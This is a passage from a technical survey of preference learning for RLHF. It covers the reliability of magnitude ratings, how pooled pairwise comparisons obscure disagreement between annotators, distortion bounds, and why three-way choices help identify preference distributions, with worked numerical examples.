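The first test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each model as a whole. CDPO favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because it takes preference strengths from real people and checks them against the same people's overall choices.

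In a simulation with a full-sized training run, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but it received exact reward differences that no person could provide. In the third experiment, which used the human data for full training, both methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO). When the researchers weighted each case by willingness to pay, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. These results roughly match the theory's prediction that knowing magnitudes helps a model choose which answers to get right, but not get more of them right.

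Other methods collect information about magnitude differently. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another, and the learner predicted their later answers better from this feedback than from ordinary choices. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people rated single clips, for example as good or bad. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) combines ratings and comparisons of the same language model answers. A reward model trained on both scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024.

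Developers can also estimate magnitude without asking about it. Kaufmann and colleagues infer preference strength from how long people take to answer. Their method recovered the sizes of reward differences better than Bradley–Terry, but its advantage shrank as response times became less reliable indicators of strength.

### Two thresholds

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, ask for something simpler than an amount. In their model, each answer has an average reward r and a spread s, which reflects how much people disagree about it. The chance of choosing *a* over *b* is

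P(a over b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Adding a constant to every r changes nothing, and neither does doubling every r and every s. These two ambiguities alone wouldn't change which gamble is best. But a typical dataset has only two answers per prompt, and one choice probability can't determine two averages and two spreads. A small gap with little disagreement looks the same as a large gap with a lot.

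The remedy is to ask whether each answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a higher one, τ₂. This amounts to labelling it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances that it passes each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer has an average reward of 1 and a spread of 1. If 98% put it above 0 and 50% above 1, the average is still 1 but the spread is only about 0.5.

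Like Bradley–Terry, this method gets magnitude from variation in people's judgments, and it requires knowing the shape of that variation. If everyone judged every answer identically, the thresholds would only sort answers into three bands. A threshold at −5 would separate a loss of −10 from a loss of −0.5, but not from a loss of −100.

The extra threshold labels improved reward models in most of the reported tests. On one dataset, adding labels from a DeepSeek language model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model did slightly better, at 59.3%. The threshold labels came from other reward models and language model judges, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger judge rather than from resolving the ambiguity.

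### Whether people can report magnitudes

The main objection to all these remedies is that people are bad at giving numerical feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that such feedback is more expressive than comparisons, but that it can be poorly calibrated, varies more between annotators and depends on the order in which people see examples.

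Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person rated two descriptions of how to sabotage a nuclear reactor, with much the same meaning, as 100 and 0 for harmfulness. These are extreme cases, but in one dataset about 20% of the ratings a person gave to near-identical material differed by at least 15 points.

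The way people give ratings also affects the results. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of answers shown one at a time with ratings of the same answers shown in pairs. The two methods implied different verdicts in 58% of 500 comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that errors in ratings weren't random, so averaging many ratings wouldn't cancel them out. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Comparisons have the same problem, since someone with no real opinion can't give a meaningful comparison either.

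Supporters of ratings can reply that a learner can use both kinds of data. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by comparing pairs and by rating each painting from 1 to 5. The experts agreed more about order when they compared pairs, with an agreement score of 0.795 out of 1, against 0.697 for ratings. The researchers therefore used comparisons for the order and added only those ratings on which experts largely agreed, to fix the scale. Scores calculated in two different ways differed by an average of 0.16 points with these ratings and 0.28 without them.

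Theory also suggests that a few questions about magnitude could be enough. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that, with *m* strategies, a number of such questions proportional to (log *m*)² keeps the loss within a constant factor that does not depend on *m*. The answers still have to be accurate.

Even consistent ratings may not measure magnitude. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 5 is not necessarily five times as good as an answer rated 1, so they prefer to measure value in money. In the game at the start of this section, people might rate losing as 1 out of 5 in both versions because it is the worst outcome. If each unit of reward is worth a dollar to them, they would pay up to $10 to turn a serious loss into a safe result, but only 50 cents for a minor loss.

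## The case that pooled comparisons hide disagreement between people

Developers usually train a reward model on anonymous answers from many annotators. Even if those people have different rewards, the model learns a single number for each output, usually meant to be the average reward across people. Anonymous pairwise data don't determine this average, even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the pooled choice probabilities are known perfectly.

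Suppose people choose *a* over *b* 60.25% of the time. If they all share one reward, *a*'s reward is 0.42 higher than *b*'s. But the same rate could come from a population in which 75% of people choose *a* 80% of the time and the other 25% choose it only 1% of the time. The majority's reward gap is then +1.39 and the minority's is −4.60, so the average gap is 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 4.60, or about −0.11, which makes *b* better on average. Collecting more anonymous answers would not reveal this, because both populations produce the same choice rate.

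This again happens because the logistic curve is flat at large gaps. If the minority disliked *a* twice as much, they would choose it 0.01% of the time instead of 1%. The pooled rate would barely move, from 60.25% to 60.00%, but the average gap would fall from −0.11 to −1.26.

One can question whether the average is the right target. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) defends the average by proving that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a well-defined ranking. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each person's reward, and changing those constants can change the ranking under a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off person", but not under an average.

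But averaging also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Under Bradley–Terry, the unit comes from people's error rates, so the minority above counts as caring strongly only because it almost never picks *a*. If those people are simply more careful annotators, the figure of −0.11 is wrong. Most of the results below share this assumption.

### What the standard fit learns

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. They prove that the standard fit combines hidden contexts by Borda count, ranking outputs by average win rate when every pair is equally common.

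Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises the average reward by 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

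The fit does rank outputs by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. That condition fails when some outputs, like the grant, are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit can put some outputs in the wrong order even when most people prefer the output with the higher average reward in every pair.

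Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the bias as unequal weighting of people. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the feature differences between paired outputs are normally distributed. The fit then recovers a weighted average of people's rewards, up to scale. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is their chance of choosing one output over the other. For someone who chooses *a* 80% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.16, and for someone who chooses it 1% of the time, it is about 0.01. The fit therefore gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences.

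The choice of pairs, which already affects the size of the fitted differences, can also change which output comes first. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common annotator types:

| Output | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If X and Y are equally common among the sampled outputs, DPO ranks Y first when Z makes up 2% of the outputs and X first when Z makes up 4%, although nobody's reward has changed.

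The fit can also favour an output that few people like much. Suppose one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third reverse the values for long and short, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the other two, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them, so the fit ranks it first.

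Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The rewards came from a choice model fitted to survey answers, so these figures measure how sensitive the rankings are to sampling, not how often real reward models go wrong.

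Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooling comparisons had a practical effect in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which standard applied. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

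Their remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each answer and score the answer by the low end of that distribution, which penalises answers whose reward differs between people or standards. In one version this cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The rule is deliberately cautious and doesn't recover the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average rewards from such comparisons.

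### What linked answers add

Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to any continuous noise curve, provided there are at least two outputs and two annotator types. They also prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises a loss averaged over the data, can't learn the variance of people's reward gaps from anonymous answers. Knowing the variance would help because it indicates how far disagreement has shifted the pooled rate from the rate that the average gap would produce.

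A learner can estimate the variance if it knows which answers came from the same person. Suppose each annotator compares *a* and *b* twice, with independent errors. If each person has a 60.25% chance of choosing *a*, 36% of people will choose it both times. In the divided population, the figure is 0.75 × 0.80² + 0.25 × 0.01², or 48%. The difference, 0.12, is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Shirali and colleagues divide this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap to estimate the variance of the reward gaps, then use that estimate to correct DPO.

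The correction is approximate because it treats the curve as a straight line when it converts one variance into the other. For the divided population, the formula gives a variance of about 1.9, but the true value is 6.7. In a simulation with three less extreme types, the correction moved DPO's policy towards the best policy.

Two answers per person still don't determine the average gap, as a third population shows:

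| Population | Pooled rate for *a* | People who choose *a* twice | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses *a* 60.25% of the time | 60.25% | 36% | +0.42 |
| 75% choose *a* 80% of the time, 25% choose it 1% | 60.25% | 48% | −0.11 |
| 60% choose *a* 88.18% of the time, 40% choose it 18.35% | 60.25% | 48% | +0.61 |

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repeated comparisons per person, two populations exist that generate the same data but have opposite rankings by average reward. Let p be the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. With *d* answers per person, a learner can find the population averages of p, p², …, pᵈ, but the average reward gap depends on the log odds of p, whose average no finite set of these averages determines. If rewards are bounded, the width of the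 range of possible average gaps shrinks towards zero as *d* grows, so many answers per person can make the ambiguity negligible.

Shirali and colleagues also consider a much richer dataset, in which one annotator of every type answers every question. The learner can then use the cases where all the types agree. If the types answer independently, the odds that they all choose *a* rather than all choosing *b* are the product of their individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of their individual log odds. Dividing this sum by the number of types gives the average gap exactly.

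The divided population can be treated as four equally common types. Three choose *a* 80% of the time, and one chooses it 1% of the time. In a group with one person from each type, all four choose *a* with probability 0.8³ × 0.01 = 0.00512 and *b* with probability 0.2³ × 0.99 = 0.00792. Dividing the log of their ratio, −0.44, by four gives the correct answer, −0.11.

But the types agree in only 1.3% of cases, so the method discards nearly all the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which train the policy directly with a loss on the comparisons, cannot avoid this. With more than three types, any such loss that converges on the best policy must ignore every case of disagreement.

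The method was tested on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. For the training data, answers to each question were resampled until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the discarded answers.

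A less wasteful alternative is to train one reward model per annotator type and average the models, but this requires knowing each annotator's type. Inferring a few types from the answers, or recovering the whole distribution of preferences, requires further assumptions or questions with more than two options.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no reward fits the pooled answers at all. Suppose three annotators rank three outputs as follows:

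| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Ana and Carla prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Each annotator is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their answers are pooled. The standard fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true rate for the majority's choice is 67%.

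The cycle matters only if the reward model can distinguish the outputs. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study reward models that turn each output into a list of features and then score the features. Suppose a model uses only one feature, which A and C share. It must give A and C the same reward, so it effectively treats them as one output. A beats B 67% of the time and C beats B 33% of the time, so the merged output beats B half the time, and the cycle is no longer visible.

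They split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different outputs as the same, and agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can fit. In the example, the one-feature model has only embedding loss and a model with all the features has only agreement cost. In experiments with simulated data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added features. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

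This is not a reason for developers to hide features to avoid cycles. A model with more features can ignore the extra ones, so its best possible fit to the pooled preferences is at least as good. In the example, the total loss is the same for both models. Where the measured total loss rose with more features, the cause is probably how the rewards were fitted or estimated. The split shows that better features can't remove the part of the loss that comes from disagreement.

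Limited features can also cause errors that Borda count never makes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank one output above another that every annotator prefers. In their construction, large disagreements about some outputs determine the weight on a feature. Two other outputs differ slightly in that feature, and the weight puts them in the wrong order. An unrestricted reward would avoid this error, because an output that everyone prefers to another also has a higher win rate.

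### How much average reward can be lost

A learner that can't identify the average reward might still choose a fairly good output. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short by its distortion. This is the best possible average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can achieve as little as half the best possible average reward.

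They put each person's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(λ(r(a) − r(b))), where σ is the logistic function and λ measures how reliably people pick the output they prefer. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) × (1 + exp(−λ)) / (1 − exp(−λ))

The proof uses an example with one very good output among many mediocre ones. Suppose λ is 5 and 20% of people value a special output at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special output at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special output then wins about 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or 50%, of its comparisons. The other outputs also win half of theirs, so the data don't show which output is special. Yet the special output's average reward is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. With many outputs, a learner that can only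 guess will almost always miss the special one and get an average reward about 2.5 times lower than it could have.

The table compares this limit with the worst that standard RLHF can do when nothing restricts how far the policy may drift:

| λ | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can beat | Upper bound for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
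| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion grows as people become more reliable, because reliable answers reveal less about how strongly people feel. When people make many errors, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so pooled rates nearly reveal how strongly people feel on average.

Limiting drift from the original model can make RLHF much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in λ. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular output C, which the original model almost never produces. The fit then sets the rewards of A and B by how often each beats C. A tiny minority that loves B can lift B's win rate slightly above A's, even though A has a far higher average reward. Because the drift limit keeps the policy away from C, the policy ends up producing B rather than A.

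Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this by not fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. For Ana, Ben and Carla, that policy gives each output a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF has the lowest worst-case distortion possible for any method, with or without a restriction on drift. NLHF can still choose the wrong output, as it would for the divided population, where most answers favour *a*.

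Recording which answers came from the same person might allow a lower distortion. When each person answers several questions, Gölz and colleagues prove the limit only for methods that rarely choose an output that loses to every other by majority vote, which include RLHF and NLHF. A method that looked for patterns within each person's answers could escape the limit, but it would sometimes have to recommend an output that loses to every other.

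### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

The impossibility results allow any pattern of disagreement. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person whose reward gap between *a* and *b* is some amount above the average gap, another person's is the same amount below it. This holds when rewards follow a normal distribution, a common assumption in economics. Under symmetry, a majority prefers *a* to *b* exactly when *a* has the higher average reward, and majorities can't form a cycle.

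Their sign estimator therefore selects the reward that matches as many individual choices as possible, regardless of the size of the predicted gaps in reward. Developers only need to change the loss function to use it. If rewards are weighted sums of known features and the comparisons are varied enough, the method recovers the average weights up to scale. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times the data instead of the usual four.

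The test used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For each of 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the learned weights and the true average weights was 41° for the sign estimator and 63° for the standard fit. The learned reward disagreed with the average reward on roughly 13% of pairs with the standard fit and under 8% with the sign estimator. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it.

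The sign estimator also did better than a method that knew which answers came from the same person and sorted people into two, three or five types. That method had little to learn from, because each simulated annotator had answered only five questions. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds real human-feedback datasets, on which the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard fit.

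Symmetry is still a strong assumption, and it fails in the cases that motivated the problem. In the divided population, the majority's gap is 1.5 above the average and the minority's is 4.5 below it. Most answers favour *a*, so the sign estimator and the standard fit both choose *a*, although *b* has the higher average reward. A clear majority cycle would show that the assumption is false, but two very different populations can produce the same pooled rate without any cycle.

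Echenique, Fallah and colleagues drop the symmetry assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) and, like Kaufmann and colleagues, use response times. They adopt a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people with stronger preferences answer faster. If everyone has the same threshold, the minority in the divided population takes about half as long to answer, on average, as the majority. Echenique and colleagues prove that a suitable weighted average of choices and response times converges to the average gap, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

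The method worked on simulated data and in an experiment where people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Language model datasets don't usually record response times, and annotators who read at different speeds would complicate the inference.

### Serving known groups differently

The average reward matters less if a system can treat people differently. In the divided population, a system that could recognise the minority would give those users *b* and the others *a*. It would need information only about which output each group prefers.

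*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops this idea for chatbots that know something about their users, such as their age or settings. The developer lists the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each one. But a user may be young, a parent and an expert at once, and training a separate policy for every combination would leave too little data for each. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mix of the policies for that user's groups. It needs one comparison per person, and the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more.

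With enough data, the distortion within each group, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most the bound that Gölz and colleagues found for whole populations. The bound is much lower if a group's members agree, and the distortion approaches 1 when nearly all of them share a favourite output and the drift limit allows the policy to choose it. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original bound still applies.

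Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on ratings that a language model gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. They generated error-free comparisons from the ratings and then measured the distortion for the worst-served group:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that uses group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
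| NLHF, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF raised the average reward of the whole population but lowered it for several groups, and it served its worst-off group less well than no training. Using groups still helped when the simulated people made errors. With λ = 4, the distortion for coffee was 1.09 with groups and 1.27 without, and for the answers it was 1.06 with groups and 1.32 without.

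Each of these tests involves a single question and a handful of options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. The method also depends on knowing the relevant groups. If the college chatbot has no data on its users' incomes, or on anything that predicts them, it still can't identify who needs to hear about the grant.

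## The case for asking about three options at once

Some researchers argue that annotators should pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two. Under certain conditions, anonymous three-way choices reveal differences between people that pooled pairwise choices hide. This works even if each person answers only one question and the developer doesn't know any groups in advance.

### How opposite preferences cancel out

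Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that people differ in their weights. A person's weights form their preference vector, β. If z is the first answer's features minus the second's, that person's reward gap is β·z, the sum of each weight times the difference in that feature. The person chooses the first answer with probability σ(β·z), where σ is the logistic function.

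Suppose half the people have the vector β and the other half have −β, so each half likes what the other dislikes. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the pooled probability of choosing the first answer is

½σ(β·z) + ½σ(−β·z) = ½

Every pair therefore splits evenly, whatever β is. The data would be the same if people's preferences were ten times stronger, concerned different features, or did not exist.

This is an extreme case of a general fact. The logistic function equals ½ + ½tanh(t/2), where tanh is a curve that changes sign when t does. If f(β) describes how common each vector is, the pooled choice probability is

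P(z) = ½ + ½ ∫ tanh(β·z/2) f(β) dβ

Any f is the sum of an even part, [f(β) + f(−β)]/2, and an odd part, [f(β) − f(−β)]/2. The even part has the same value at β and −β, so the contributions of these two vectors to the integral cancel. Only the odd part, which measures how much more common each vector is than its opposite, affects the data. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, reach the same conclusion for a related model that doesn't fix the shape of the noise.

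For example, if 60% of people have β and 40% have −β, the pairwise choice probabilities are the same as if 20% had β and the other 80% tossed a coin. So even with complete pairwise data, a developer could not tell a deeply divided population from a mostly indifferent one.

### What the third option reveals

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C. Half the people give them rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the other half give them −1, 0 and 1. Everyone follows the Plackett–Luce model.

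| Choice | Type 1 | Type 2 | Both types pooled | If everyone is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| B over C | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| A over C | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| A as best of three | 67% | 9% | 38% | 33% |
| B as best of three | 24% | 24% | 24% | 33% |
| C as best of three | 9% | 67% | 38% | 33% |

The divided and indifferent populations make the same pairwise choices but different three-way choices. When offered all three options, the divided population chooses B less often than the indifferent one does, because B is nobody's favourite.

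A third option helps because supporters and opponents no longer have equal and opposite effects. Suppose half the people value an answer at 1 and half at −1, and everyone values the alternatives at 0. When there is one alternative, supporters choose the divisive answer 73% of the time and opponents 27%. These are 23 points above and below an even split, so they cancel. When there are two alternatives, an even split gives each answer a third. Supporters now choose the divisive answer 58% of the time, 24 points above a third, and opponents choose it 16% of the time, 18 points below. The pooled share rises to 37%, which shows that people disagree.

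This signal weakens quickly as preferences become milder, because it depends on the square of the rewards. In the table, B's share differs from a third by two standard errors after about 110 answers. If all the rewards were half as large, B's share would be 31%, and the same test would take about 1,300 answers.

The developer needs the third option to discover the types, but not to sort people into types it already knows. If it knew the rewards of both types in the table, it could calculate that someone who chose A over C has an 88% probability of belonging to type 1. The probability is also 88% for someone who picked A as the best of three.

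Chidambaram and colleagues use three-way answers in EM-DPO, an algorithm that trains a separate language model for each type. It begins with a guess about the types and uses each annotator's answers to calculate how likely that person is to belong to each one. It then trains each type's model on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The developer chooses the number of types. With only one pairwise answer per person, the algorithm can't reliably find opposite types, because many different sets of types fit the data equally well.

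If the developer must give everyone the same model, a second algorithm looks for the policy that minimises the largest regret of any type, where regret is the gap between a type's expected reward and what it would get under its own best policy. In the example, always giving A leaves type 2 two units short of its favourite, while always giving B leaves both types one unit short. If everyone were indifferent, it wouldn't matter which answer the model gave. But A, B and C have the same average reward in both populations, so a developer who cares only about average reward would gain nothing from telling the two populations apart.

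### The theorem from economics

The positive result comes from research on consumer choice. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of β, without assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has four conditions:

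- Each question offers at least three options. People only have to pick the best one.
- The features of every option vary continuously in all directions around zero, though the range can be very small.
- A person's preferences are independent of the features of the options they see.
- The distribution of β is not too spread out. If m_l is the average of the length of β raised to the power l, every m_l must be finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This is the Carleman condition. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it, but the lognormal distribution, which has a long tail, does not.

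The theorem also requires that each person follows the Plackett–Luce model and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward as an open question.

In a working paper with the same title, Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009) give a proof that shows how to calculate the distribution. Suppose two options have all their features at zero and the third has features x. Someone whose reward for the third option is a = β·x picks it with probability exp(a)/(2 + exp(a)). When a is small, this is approximately

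1/3 + (2/9)a + (1/27)a² − (1/81)a³ + …

The pooled share depends on the population averages of a, a², a³ and so on. A learner can find each average in turn from how the share changes as x moves away from zero. Moving x in different directions shows how much people vary in the weight they give each feature, and whether people who value brevity also tend to value humour. The Carleman condition ensures that only one distribution has all these averages.

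With only one option at zero, the same expansion is 1/2 + a/4 − a³/48 + …, which has no even powers of a after the constant. Bajari and colleagues prove that this happens only for pairs. With J options at zero, each coefficient is a nonzero factor times a polynomial in J with whole-number coefficients, the first of which is 1 and the last 1 or −1. The only positive whole number that can make such a polynomial zero is 1, so no term disappears when two or more options are at zero.

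The conditions fit language models imperfectly. Some features of a text, such as whether it contains a refusal, can't vary continuously. Bajari and colleagues noted in 2009 that nobody had studied how to identify people's weights on such features. The independence condition is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random. It is less plausible when users judge answers to their own prompts, because people who ask for poems may have different preferences than people who ask for code.

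### What pairs can still identify

Pairwise data preserve the odd powers, including the first, so under the same conditions complete pairwise data determine the average of everyone's weights, and therefore the average reward. This is consistent with the earlier result that anonymous pairs can't determine an average reward, because that result allows any rewards for a fixed list of outputs. Here, a developer can create answers that differ by as little as they like and assume that rewards change in proportion to those differences.

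In the divided population from the previous section, most choices favoured *a* although *b* had the higher average reward. If the developer makes a new answer that differs from *b* in the same way as *a* does, but only a tenth as much, the reward gap shrinks from +1.39 to +0.139 for 75% of people and from −4.60 to −0.460 for the rest. The logistic curve is nearly straight over this range, and people choose the new answer over *b* 49.8% of the time. Most choices now correctly favour *b*, but by so little that the developer would need to collect a very large number of them to be sure.

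So in this model, learning how people differ around the average requires three-way choices, unless we add an assumption. Gautier and Kitamura show that pairwise choices identify the full distribution if all the preference vectors lie in one hemisphere, meaning that there is some combination of features that everyone likes. In economics, for example, we can often reasonably assume that everyone prefers a lower price. Two people then can't have exactly opposite preferences, which would cancel out in pairwise data.

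The equivalent for a chatbot might be accuracy. Suppose half the people give a formal style a weight of +1 and half give it −1, but everyone gives accuracy a weight of +1. If one answer is one unit more formal and one unit more accurate than another, the reward gap is 2 for half the people and 0 for the other half, so people choose that answer 69% of the time. They would choose it 73% of the time if nobody cared about style. The shared preference for accuracy therefore makes the disagreement about style detectable from pairwise comparisons.

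The hemisphere assumption restricts the odd part, so the data can contradict it. But Gautier and Kitamura's proof also requires features that take every possible value, which rules out bounded or binary features. Fox and colleagues need only small variation in the features, but they assume the logistic formula.

Bajari and colleagues mention that pairs are also sufficient if a person's weight on one feature is statistically independent of their weights on the others. The average of β₁β₂² is then the average of β₁ times the average of β₂². Pairwise data determine the averages of β₁β₂² and β₁, so dividing the first by the second gives the average of β₂², as long as the average of β₁ isn't zero. Independence is much less plausible for language models, since someone who values detail probably also tolerates length.

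These results weaken the claim that asking about three options at once is necessary. It is necessary if the developer allows for any distribution of preferences, but perhaps not if everyone agrees about at least one thing.

### Preferences that rise and fall together

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without features or annotator types. They assume that people's utilities for n options follow a joint normal distribution, usually called a correlated probit model. Each option has an average utility μ, and a covariance matrix Σ describes how much the utilities vary and how they move together. The chance of choosing i over j is

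P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij), where s_ij² = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s_ij is the standard deviation of the gap between the two utilities. A pairwise probability therefore determines only the ratio of the average gap to s_ij.

The problem is clearest when all the average utilities are equal, because people then split evenly between any two options, whatever the correlations are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a classic example in which people choose among a blue bus and two red buses from different makers. If people care almost entirely about colour, their utilities for the two red buses are nearly the same, so about half of them pick the blue bus and about a quarter pick each red one. If the three utilities vary independently and by the same amount, a third of people pick each bus. Every pairwise comparison is 50% in both cases.

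Their Theorem 3.2 extends this to any averages. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ produce the same pairwise probabilities. This remains true even after removing the harmless ambiguities that come from adding the same amount to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number.

Complete pairwise preference data can fail to identify a reward partly because there are more unknowns than pairwise probabilities. With three options, the learner needs five numbers: two average gaps, the spreads of those gaps and the correlation between them. Fixing the scale reduces these to four, but there are only three pairwise probabilities. With n options there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairwise probabilities, so adding options increases the shortfall.

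The missing information concerns the averages as well as the correlations. When the average utilities all differ, the proof changes them slightly and then adjusts the spreads to keep every ratio the same. These two populations show how large the difference can be:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilities of A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0 |
| Spread of the gap between A and B | 1 | 1 |
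| Spread of the gap between B and C | 1 | 2 |
| Spread of the gap between A and C | 1 | 1.5 |
| A over B | 69% | 69% |
| B over C | 69% | 69% |
| A over C | 84% | 84% |
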